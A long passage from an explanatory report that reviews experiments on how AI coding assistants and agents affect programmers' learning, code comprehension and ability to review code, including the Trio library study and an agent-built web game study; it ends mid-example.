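The developer can see that the code requests a product's rating and puts it on the page, and opening a product page shows the right number. But the empty brackets near the end make React send the request only once, when the rating first appears. If a customer clicks through to another product and React keeps this part of the page in place, the new product appears with the old product's rating. The brackets should contain `productId` so that React sends a new request whenever the product changes.

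A front-end developer, who builds the part of a site that users see, would probably notice the empty brackets immediately. Despite fifteen years of experience, the back-end developer doesn't know what the brackets mean, much like the student who had never seen the two colons in `[::-1]`. The experience still helps, because this developer may think to test a second product when a beginner wouldn't.

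One Microsoft developer said domain knowledge protected them from the AI's fabrications, and worried about missing more of them as that knowledge went out of date. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who keeps approving work but can no longer follow it. They present this as a risk and didn't measure how many developers it applies to. AI may also help people learn an unfamiliar field. In 35.3% of the answers, developers said it helped them understand code or learn faster, though the researchers didn't test their understanding.

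*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the React example. The researchers surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them about technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make software harder to change later. One interviewee, a front-end developer with three to five years' experience, had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology. The developer could check that the program behaved as intended but not the code underneath. That kind of checking would reveal the problem with the rating on the shop's website only if the developer happened to switch products during a test.

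In the survey, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-written code, but they may not be able to check all of it when there is too much to read. Another front-end developer generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, had still not looked at every file.

Nineteen of the 20 interviewees said they try to understand unfamiliar technology before handing the work to AI. Three of the 20 had at first delegated such work directly but later changed their approach. Fifteen asked an AI to explain the technology, while six consulted documentation or other references. An AI's explanation is convenient, but it may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A back-end developer with more than ten years' experience described working more independently, by researching the technology personally and building a small project to try it out. A developer who had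 built even a small React page and switched between two products would have a much better chance of spotting the empty brackets.

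## Learning a programming library with and without an AI assistant

The back-end developer who built a small project to learn an unfamiliar technology could have asked an AI to write it instead. That choice may affect how well a developer can later check code that uses the technology. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use a Python library that was new to all of them, gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without AI. They assigned the assistant at random because keen learners may be more likely to write the code themselves, which could skew a comparison of people who already work one way or the other.

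### What Trio does

The library, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program gets on with one job while it waits for another. Suppose the online shop's program needs 2.5 seconds to load some ratings, and a developer wants a timer to count the seconds in the meantime:

```python
import trio

async def timer():
    for second in range(1, 4):
        await trio.sleep(1)
        print(second)

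async def load_ratings():
    await trio.sleep(2.5)   # stands in for a slow database
    print("ratings loaded")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(timer)
        nursery.start_soon(load_ratings)
    print("done")

trio.run(main)
```

The words `async def` mark a function that can pause, and `await` runs such a function and lets other jobs run while it waits. A nursery is a block that starts several jobs together and ends only when all of them have finished. This program prints 1, 2, "ratings loaded", 3 and "done", and takes about three seconds. Running the two functions one after the other would take 5.5 seconds.

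The participants' first task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Both tasks came with instructions, some starter code and a short explanation of the relevant parts of Trio.

### Three kinds of quiz question

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points in total. Conceptual questions tested whether people understood how the library works, for example what happens when one job in a nursery fails and nothing handles the error. (Trio cancels the other jobs in the nursery and passes the error on.) Code-reading questions tested whether people could work out what a program does. For the program above, a question of this kind could be about the order of the printed lines.

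Debugging questions tested whether people could find an error and explain it. One of them showed a nursery that the code opened incorrectly. A question in the same style might show this timer and ask why it prints 1, 2 and 3 all at once:

```python
async def timer():
    for second in range(1, 4):
        trio.sleep(1)
        print(second)
```

The code is missing `await` before `trio.sleep(1)`. Without it, Python creates a coroutine (a call that is ready to run) but never runs it. The program prints a warning that the coroutine was never awaited, but it doesn't crash. A reviewer who doesn't know that the call needs `await` could easily read the line as a one-second pause and approve the code.

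Of the three kinds of questions, debugging questions are the most similar to code review, although people asked to find a fault know there is one, as participants did in the planted-fault experiment.

### How the experiment worked

Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a crowdworking platform and paid each a flat $150. All participants had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. After a warm-up exercise without AI, they had 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o. The assistant had access to their code and could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks on request.

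The researchers told participants to finish as fast as possible. They also said that a quiz would follow, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported the research through its fellowship programme. Participants had up to 25 minutes for the quiz.

The researchers ran four pilot studies before the main experiment, and forbidden AI use spoiled two of them. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second, with 107 people, but about 25% still broke the rule, some of them during the quiz as well. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Such cheating would normally hide a difference between the groups, because it makes them more alike. Other online experiments that rely on participants' promises not to use AI may have the same problem.

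In the third pilot, people found answers to some quiz questions in the code printed with other questions, so the researchers split the quiz over several pages. In the fourth pilot, people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax, and only 60% of them finished both tasks. The researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment.

### Lower scores and no clear saving in time

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the unaided group averaged 67% (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). At that effect size, a randomly chosen member of the unaided group would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people, and the data are consistent with a true d from about 0.2 to 1.3.

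Shen and Tamkin describe the score gap between AI users and unaided participants both as 17% and as 4.15 points out of 27, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows an unaided average of about 65%, which fits the 15% figure better. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The 17% and 15% figures are percentage points, so reports that AI users scored "17% lower" are easy to misread. A fall from 67% to 50% is 17 percentage points, but a relative drop of about a quarter.

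AI users took about 23 minutes on average and unaided participants about 25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). This is only weak evidence that AI saves no time. Four of the 26 unaided participants reached the 35-minute limit before completing the second task, while every AI user completed it, so the unaided average understates the time that group needed. The unaided group scored higher on the quiz even though these four hadn't finished the work.

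### Most participants were not juniors

Of the 52 participants, 29 reported seven or more years of coding experience, 19 reported four to six, and four reported one to three. Anthropic's summary nonetheless calls them "mostly junior". DevClass' *Anthropic research* (2026) repeats this description, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* refers at one point to "52 junior engineers".

Of the 52 participants, 38 had already used asyncio, Python's built-in library for asynchronous programming. On a five-question test of the subject before the experiment, six people in the unaided group got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. That would favour the unaided group, but the AI group was faster in the warm-up, averaging 6.5 minutes to the unaided group's 8. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result (d = 0.725).

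The participants were therefore working programmers learning a new tool, not beginners learning to program. The results are most relevant to people like the back-end developer who had never learned React. At every level of experience, AI users had a lower average score than unaided participants, which suggests that experience doesn't fully prevent people from learning less with AI. But the experiment can't show how AI affects juniors. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, a critical blog post, suggests that AI made the least experienced participants much faster without reducing how much they learned, but this is based on two people with AI and two without.

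### Debugging and code reading

The gap between the groups was largest for debugging questions and smallest for code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison, and the quiz had fewer than five questions of each kind on average, so one unusually hard question could change the order of the gaps.

The paper's abstract states that AI use impairs conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, but the planned test covered only the total score. The evidence is particularly weak for code reading, where the groups differed least. Shen and Tamkin suggest, sensibly, that this gap was small because both groups had to read code during the tasks.

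The result also doesn't show that anyone lost a skill, because nobody had used Trio before. The AI group learned less about it than the unaided group did. Finding out whether AI use erodes existing skills would require testing the same people before and after a period of AI use.

If the debugging gap is real, it matters more for review than the reading gap would. A developer may understand a correct Trio program and still miss a forgotten `await`, because the line looks almost the same without it.

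### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median unaided participant had three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Only two of the 12 people who completed both tasks without errors were in the unaided group.

Many of the errors were mistyped names, which teach little about Trio. But the unaided group also met more errors that came from misunderstanding the library, such as the warning about a missing `await`. Another came from writing `nursery.start_soon(timer())` instead of `nursery.start_soon(timer)`. The extra brackets call the function too early, so Trio receives a coroutine when it needs a function. The quiz covered these topics, and someone who had spent five minutes working out why a timer didn't pause would have a good chance of recognising the same fault later.

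This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The assistant reduced errors, but AI users also spent less time actively coding, and one admitted to getting lazy and reading the introduction to Trio less closely. Either the reduction in errors or these changes in how people worked could have lowered the scores. To separate these causes, researchers could give two groups the same assistant, plant small faults in the code that one group receives, and later test both groups without AI. Pădurean and colleagues' platform for beginners already plants faults in this way.

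*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, another critical blog post, points to a group of AI users who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code. They took longer than any other group of AI users and had the lowest scores, which seems odd if errors help people learn. But Shen and Tamkin's explanation depends on people resolving the errors themselves, and this group left much of that work to the assistant. Another group ran into many errors, fixed them themselves and averaged 65%. The comparison fits the explanation but is far too small to confirm it.

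### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted AI users into six patterns, based mainly on what they asked and how often:

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
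| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Asked for code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

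The table covers 24 of the 26 AI users. The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, much the same as the unaided group. Anthropic notes in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between how people used AI and what they retained, so these averages don't show that developers can use AI without learning less as long as they ask for explanations. InfoQ draws roughly that conclusion, writing that the way developers interacted with AI determined their results more than whether they used it. Anthropic also writes, earlier in the same summary, that how people used AI influenced what they retained.

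The later caution is right, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Suppose half of them were curious about Trio and would have scored 69% however they used it, while the other half only wanted to finish and would have scored 33%. If the curious half asked questions and the other half asked for code, the two averages would be the same as in the experiment, even though asking questions taught nobody anything extra. Poor understanding may also cause a pattern of use rather than result from it. Someone who is lost will probably keep asking for help with debugging, take a long time and do badly on the quiz.

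The groups are also very small. The reported gap and effect size imply that individual scores typically varied by about 21 percentage points around the average. With that much variation, the margin of error for a group's average is nearly 30 points either way for two people and about 15 for seven. The top group's 86% could easily be due to two strong programmers. The researchers also formed the groups after watching what people did and could have divided them in many ways, so some large differences would probably have appeared by chance.

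Because access to the assistant was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that it lowered the average score in this setting, but not which kind of use was responsible. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programming that cites the experiment as causal evidence, also treats the comparison between patterns of use as descriptive.

To test a pattern of AI use, researchers have to influence how people use the AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists six experiments that did so in various subjects, for example by instructing the AI to withhold answers or by requiring learners to take notes. In four, the learners later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on tests. In one of the other two, a specially designed tutor was no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice made students paste fewer questions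 into the AI but didn't improve their exam results.

These experiments support the general idea that people learn more when AI helps them think instead of giving them the answer, but they don't show whether any of the six patterns works. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that researchers can assign a type of help but not what people do with it. A learner can click through hints without thinking, or check a complete answer line by line.

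### Criticism of the experiment

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the experiment compared people who had tools with people who had none. The unaided group worked in an online interview platform, apparently without the code completion that programmers normally use, while AI users could get syntax from the assistant. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of completion times. It is less of a problem for the quiz result, because the unaided group scored higher even though poor tools should have made learning harder. However, if struggling with errors helps people learn, the lack of tools may partly explain that group's higher scores. With ordinary code completion, they might have met fewer errors and remembered less.

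Time pressure may also have mattered. Participants were paid the same however much they learned, and one AI user said they had wanted to understand Trio much better but knew there wouldn't be time. Developers with a tight deadline may behave similarly, but those who expect to use a library for years have more reason to study the assistant's code, so their loss might be smaller.

Both blog posts object that a quiz taken minutes after the tasks measures immediate recall rather than lasting skill. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills usually form over months or years. The sicpers.info post also objects that other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because the paper doesn't name the platform or include the assistant's full instructions or the full quiz. Shen and Tamkin did publish annotated session records, so others can check their descriptions of participants' behaviour.

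Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* concentrates on speed. Nine AI users typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and four did some of each. Goedecke estimates that AI users would have been 25% faster than the unaided group if the people who retyped code were excluded. But removing slow workers from only one group makes that group look faster, so this doesn't establish how much time pasting saves. The people who retyped code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it. Spending more time on the code may therefore teach people little, though participants chose for themselves whether to retype or paste.

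Goedecke also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already old. The model's age probably matters little for people who delegated the work, because GPT-4o could solve both tasks completely. A newer model might give better explanations to people who asked for them.

Goedecke objects that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by completing more tasks. In the experiment, AI users averaged about 75% of the unaided group's quiz score. If that means they learned 75% as much per task, they would need to complete a third more tasks to keep up, but at the speed they worked they could have completed only about 9% more. With a tool that doubled their output, they could learn more overall than the unaided group, as long as the additional tasks taught something new. Quiz scores are only a rough measure of learning, though, because some participants could probably answer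 a few questions from what they already knew about asyncio.

### Follow-up experiments

The closest follow-up tested students in place of working programmers. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, and their co-authors analysed results from 55 first-year computing students who had 30 minutes to solve three problems in the C language. One group used ChatGPT and the other used Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming problems, compared with 69% for the others, but did worse when both groups answered ten questions without AI:

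| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Both gaps, 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations, were statistically significant and similar in size to the one in the Trio experiment. The difference was still there two days later, which partly addresses the objection about immediate recall. However, students answered the same questions both times, and the first attempt may have helped them remember.

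The questions covered general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions. For one question, students had to recall a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the web-search group and 48% of the ChatGPT group did so accurately. People remember code better when they wrote it themselves, as the planted-fault experiment also found. Recall of submitted code is weak evidence of whether students could find a fault in somebody else's code. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes instead of 24, which may explain part of the difference in recall.

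Contractor and Reyes found the opposite outside programming. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, although they could not use AI on either test.

The instructions may explain much of the contrast. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them partly for performance, while Shen and Tamkin told people to finish quickly and paid everyone the same. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups spent about the same time on the work. Of those who used AI, 61% used it only to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9% simply had it do the work. Learning facts for an essay is also quite different from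 learning to write Trio code, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered.

Across programming studies, the average effect of AI assistance on learning is close to zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners, all published before the Trio experiment. When students couldn't use AI in the final test, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had learned without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. When they could use AI in the test, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, so an exam that allows AI can be a misleading measure of skill.

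The Trio result is worse than the average but consistent with it, since a true loss of 0.3 standard deviations would fit both. The results of the ten studies also varied widely, and only four of the studies were experiments, so the average may combine the effects of helpful and harmful ways of teaching with AI.

Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggests that people may also do worse once the AI is gone because they are less persistent. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, those who had used AI performed worse without it and were more likely to give up. AI users could therefore have scored lower on the Trio quiz partly because they tried less hard on difficult questions, not only because they knew less. These two causes would call for different remedies, and a quiz score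 alone can't distinguish them.

All these experiments used chat assistants, which people have to ask before they get any code. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require even less participation. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people had to extend programs they had built with an agent, which helps to test this prediction.

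## Understanding one's own program after an agent wrote it

Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers had learned a library. A developer who has just accepted an agent's changes also needs to understand the program they are about to submit. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computing students build a small web game, answer questions about their own code and then extend it.

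The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players placed two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a row or column won. Students had 50 minutes to build it in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent or a chatbot, both running GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The agent edited the student's files, showed the changes for the student to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets a few lines long, so students had to write the game themselves.

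The experiment therefore compares participants who delegated the code with participants who had a little help writing it. The researchers chose a limited chatbot over a ban on AI because bans are hard to enforce, as Shen and Tamkin found in their spoiled pilots. The chatbot was far more restricted than the Trio experiment's assistant, which could write complete solutions, so the results can't show whether agents reduce understanding more than ordinary chat assistants do.

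### Questions about the students' own code

After students submitted the game, GPT-5.2 helped turn each student's program into 12 questions. Students couldn't open their files, though some questions showed a piece of the code. The researchers hadn't told them to expect any questions. Many programs contained something like this:

```javascript
const statusElement = document.getElementById("status");

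function renderBoard() {
  cells.forEach((cell, i) => {
    const row = Math.floor(i / 5);
    const col = i % 5;
    cell.textContent = board[row][col];
  });
}
```

The first line finds the part of the page that shows whose turn it is. The function goes through the 25 squares, works out each one's row and column, and displays the symbol stored there. For this program, the four kinds of question might look like this:

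| What the question tested | Example | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling names | Which of these functions does your program contain: `renderBoard`, `endTurn`, `setupGame`? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognising one's own version | Did you have `const col = i % 5` or `const col = i - 5 * row`? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | What is `renderBoard` for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
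| Effect of a change | What happens if the page's `status` element gets the ID `game-status` but the JavaScript stays the same? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Averaged over the four kinds, students with the agent scored about 67% and those with the chatbot about 84%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for the first three kinds but not for the last (p = 0.92).

The largest gap is the least relevant to review. Both versions of the `col` line give the same result, so a student who understood the program perfectly might still not remember which one it contained, and people who typed the line themselves have an advantage. Random guessing would give 50%, so the agent group's 59% suggests that many of them had barely looked at the code. The question about purpose is better evidence about review, because a reviewer has to connect a piece of code with what it is for.

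Predicting the effect of a change is even closer to finding a fault. In the example, the JavaScript would keep looking for an element called `status`, so the message about whose turn it is would never update. Students with the agent were about as good at this as the others. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The questions can't have been very easy, since the chatbot group got a quarter of them wrong. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so there could still be a considerable gap between the groups.

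The agent group's JavaScript files were also longer, averaging 125 lines to the chatbot group's 83, mainly because their games were more complete. Although questions about an unfinished program might have been easier, the agent group still scored significantly lower on comprehension when the statistical model included the game's completeness, and including it barely improved the model's predictions.

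### Extending the game without the agent

Students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this part.

Students with the agent met more of the 15 requirements on the original game and finished sooner. On the extension, they scored about 4 percentage points higher than the chatbot group after adjustment for a web development quiz taken beforehand. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment shows no clear difference. When Balepur and colleagues also controlled for the accuracy of the original game, the agent group scored lower than the chatbot group.

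The control matters because the extension score partly measured the game each student started with. For example, a student with the chatbot might have run out of time before writing the code that detects a win, and would have to write it before adding the four-corner rule. A student whose agent finished the game could start on the new rule immediately. Six of the 12 requirements for the extension automatically counted as failed if the game had no working turns or no way of detecting a win.

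Balepur and colleagues used a path model to separate these influences. Better starting code raised the agent group's extension score by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. Another 6 points in the group's favour came through neither route and could easily be chance. These three effects add up to the group's 4-point advantage. On this reading, the two groups' extension scores were similar because the agent's better code made up for a real loss of understanding.

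That is plausible, but less reliable than the unadjusted comparison. The researchers randomly assigned the tools, not the accuracy of the first game. A student who completes the game by hand is probably a stronger programmer than one whose agent completes it, so comparing students with equally good games may mean comparing strong chatbot users with average agent users. The quiz corrects for some of this, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure all of a student's skill at building a website. The chatbot group had also practised with the chatbot for up to 50 minutes, whereas the agent group had a five-minute warm-up.

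People could also struggle to extend an agent's code because the code itself is unusually hard to change. Borg (2025) found no systematic advantage or disadvantage when developers extended code that somebody else had written with an AI assistant. This makes that explanation less likely, though an assistant's code may differ from an agent's.

### Equally good games from unequal programmers

The quiz also allowed Balepur and colleagues to ask whether stronger students got more out of either tool. They used a regression of this form:

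outcome = β₀ + β₁ × chatbot + β₂ × quiz + β₃ × (chatbot × quiz)

The variable "chatbot" is 1 for students with the chatbot and 0 for students with the agent. For the agent group, every term containing it is zero, so β₂ is how much the outcome rises with the quiz score. For the chatbot group, the rise is β₂ + β₃. The last term, called an interaction, lets skill matter more with one tool than with the other.

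With the invented values β₀ = 0.9, β₁ = −0.6, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 0.6, a student who scored 50% on the quiz and one who scored 90% would both meet 90% of the game's requirements when using the agent. With the chatbot, the weaker student would meet 60% and the stronger one 84%.

Students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games with the chatbot, but quiz scores didn't predict accuracy with the agent because nearly everyone did well. Comprehension rose with quiz scores in both groups, so weaker students using the agent handed in work as good as the stronger students' but understood it less. Within the agent group, after adjusting for how students wrote their prompts, three more correct answers on the 12-question quiz were associated with a comprehension score about 14 points higher.

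Building a working game normally shows that a person can write the code and work out why it fails. When an agent can do both, a working game shows only that the person could describe what they wanted and get the agent to finish. A team leader who sees two equally good games can't tell which developer could explain their game's code, so the leader has little basis for choosing one of them to review someone else's code.

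Asking developers about their code would reveal more about how well they understand it. Having them extend it without the agent might not, because quiz scores didn't clearly predict how well students in the agent group did on the extension. However, 27 people are too few to rule out a link.

The difficulty of the task also affects how much finished work hides differences in skill. If the agent had repeatedly broken the game, stronger students would probably have fixed more of it, and accuracy would again have reflected skill. Current agents can complete much larger programs than GPT-4.1 could, so finished work probably now hides differences in skill even on tasks that once required an experienced developer.

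### Copied prompts and accepted edits

Students with the agent worked in different ways, and Balepur and colleagues compared the comprehension scores of those who did each of the following at least once:

| What students did | Students | Average comprehension | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the task's requirements into a prompt | 25 | 65% | 67% |
| Turned requirements into technical instructions | 9 | 74% | 68% |
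| Reported a problem for the agent to fix | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Asked the agent to explain the project | 6 | 64% | 69% |
| Sent a new prompt, which accepted the last edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Accepted all edits with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Edited or rejected the agent's changes | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Copying accounted for 79% of all prompts. Students who wrote technical instructions, such as which HTML element should hold the status message, understood their code better than those who copied, although the two groups had similar quiz scores. Writing such instructions may make people think about the code. But students also need to know something about the program to write them, so better understanding may have led to the prompts.

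Balepur and colleagues write that students who copied the requirements had the lowest comprehension, but students who asked for explanations in fact scored slightly lower. In the Trio experiment, by contrast, people who asked for explanations did comparatively well. Neither experiment assigned people a way of working, and these groups are tiny.

Students who accepted edits file by file did best, though they still scored below the chatbot group's average. They also had the highest quiz scores. After adjustment for quiz scores, the model predicts that a student who let every edit through automatically would score 33 points lower than one who accepted every edit file by file. This is an exploratory analysis of 27 people, and clicking on each file doesn't prove that a student read it. The result still suggests that a record of approvals is weak evidence of understanding unless it shows how people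 approved the edits.

The students had a fair idea of how much they understood. Those with the agent rated their understanding lower than those with the chatbot. Across both groups, each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a comprehension score about 12 points higher, and the ratings explained about a third of the variation in scores. Some of that link reflects the difference between the two groups. Still, self-ratings were informative in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, unlike in the assertion study, perhaps because people find it easier to tell whether they understand a program than whether they have judged a single line correctly.

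Students knew about the gap but still wanted to use an agent. Even those who had used only the chatbot preferred an agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One student who used the agent rarely reviewed its changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Others saw no need to read the code because they could see the game working.

### Two experiments that found no clear loss

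In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab et al., 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar sports website with 3,818 lines of code. Each student added one feature without GitHub Copilot and then another with it. Copilot reduced the time for the first part of the task from about 21 minutes to 11 and raised the average number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly, at 52% without Copilot and 48% with it (p = 0.59).

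Passing tests was again a poor indicator of understanding. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but got 5 of the 15 points for comprehension. Students in the top half for comprehension went straight from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. This fits the higher scores of students who accepted edits file by file, but stronger programmers may simply check more.

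Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with 247 files. The task resembled a new developer's first assignment and required changes to at least five files. Eleven students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and ten could use only ordinary web resources. Everyone then sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. The average comprehension score was 59% with ChatGPT and 62% without it. Six of the eleven ChatGPT users completed the task, as did four of the ten others. In a similar second task without any outside help, only one person from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group succeeded.

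Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide large differences in how much people depend on AI. They sorted participants from both groups into three types. The eight "AI-steered" developers, who needed AI to understand the system or plan the change, scored 36% on comprehension on average. The ten "understanding-gated" developers, who could do both themselves but often needed help to write the code, averaged 76%. The three "self-sufficient" developers, who could do everything themselves, averaged 73%.

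These gaps aren't evidence that dependence on AI reduces comprehension, because the researchers used developers' sketches and answers to classify them, so someone who drew a poor sketch was more likely to count as AI-steered. But completed work was again a misleading guide to understanding, since it would have made the developers who understood the system least look better than the others. Four of the five AI-steered developers with ChatGPT completed the first task, compared with only three of the ten understanding-gated developers, some of whom had no AI.

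### Sample size, tool or task

Both experiments were too small to contradict Balepur and colleagues. In the online-shop experiment, the margin of error for the difference in comprehension is about 22 percentage points, so a true loss of 17 points, like the one among the web-game students, would fit the data. In the Copilot experiment, the margin is about 11 points if students' two scores were moderately correlated, so the true loss could be as large as about 15 points. Students in that experiment also always used Copilot second, after 30 minutes with the same website. That familiarity should have raised their scores with Copilot and may have hidden some of the harm.

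A larger experiment did find a loss of understanding. In *More Code, Less Understanding*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people each complete one programming task with AI tools such as Copilot and another without them, in varying order. The participants were students, researchers and 14 professional developers. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's code, and participants could look at the code while answering. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjustment for the task, code length and other variables, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11).

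The drop appeared in every group, including the professionals. Years of programming experience did not significantly predict correct answers, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. The statistical model did not include an interaction between experience and AI, so it doesn't show whether the drop was smaller for experienced people. The drop was largest where AI helped most. When master's students wrote a set of automated tests, AI raised the median completeness of their work from 42.5 to 100 points, but average accuracy on the questions fell from 93% to 55%. Only 12 students did this task, counting those with and without AI, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

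Given these results, the tool probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since people can lose understanding even without an agent that does all the editing. An agent may still make the loss worse. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in an existing codebase with either Copilot's chat assistant or its agent. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7% but didn't significantly improve correctness, and developers moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it. The study measured speed, workload and behaviour, but not what the developers understood.

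The choice of code to ask about probably matters more. Students who built the web game with the chatbot had written nearly all of the code they were asked about, while those with the agent had written little of it. On the sports website, each feature took about 80 lines, and many questions concerned the thousands of lines that were already there. No student had written those lines, with or without Copilot, so they had less understanding to lose by using it. Martin-Lopez and colleagues also had people change an existing program, but asked them only about the changes.

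Developers at work mostly change existing software, so working on the sports website or the online shop is closer to their jobs than building a game from scratch. But they have to review the change itself, and the experiments in which people were asked about their own code are the ones that found a loss of understanding.

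## Skill after months and years of practice with AI

Most of the experiments on learning and comprehension tested people soon after they finished a task. Any loss could fade as people keep practising, or grow as they hand more of the same work to AI.

### Two days and one week later

In Bergh and Vassar's experiment at the University of New South Wales, first-year students who had used ChatGPT were about as far behind the web-search group two days later as they had been immediately after the session. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they forgot, which suggests the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with.

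Students' memory of their own code changed more. The share of ChatGPT users who couldn't recall any line they had submitted rose from 24% to 41%, while it stayed at 4% among web-search users. But accurate recall fell by 20 percentage points to 65% in the web-search group, compared with 3 points to 45% in the ChatGPT group.

Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The researchers report no comparison of how much the two groups remembered, so most of the deficit could come from the students who pasted. They also cite an earlier experiment in which AI had no significant effect on what Python beginners retained, either immediately or a week later.

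In the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, graders rated the essays of students who had AI do the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the same students scored 0.14 standard deviations below the group that had never had AI. On the knowledge test, the lead of students who had used AI mainly for explanations fell only from 0.34 to 0.24 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because only a handful of students had AI do all the work, and they chose to do so.

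### Inferring AI use from practice records

Researchers can't realistically keep a random half of programmers away from AI for years. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao instead follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise on short programming problems and compete in timed contests. Only contest results determine a user's rating, which measures skill relative to other users, as in chess.

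Codeforces records what people submit but not whether AI wrote it, so Yao infers AI use from the pattern of submissions. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list, and a user submits this:

```python
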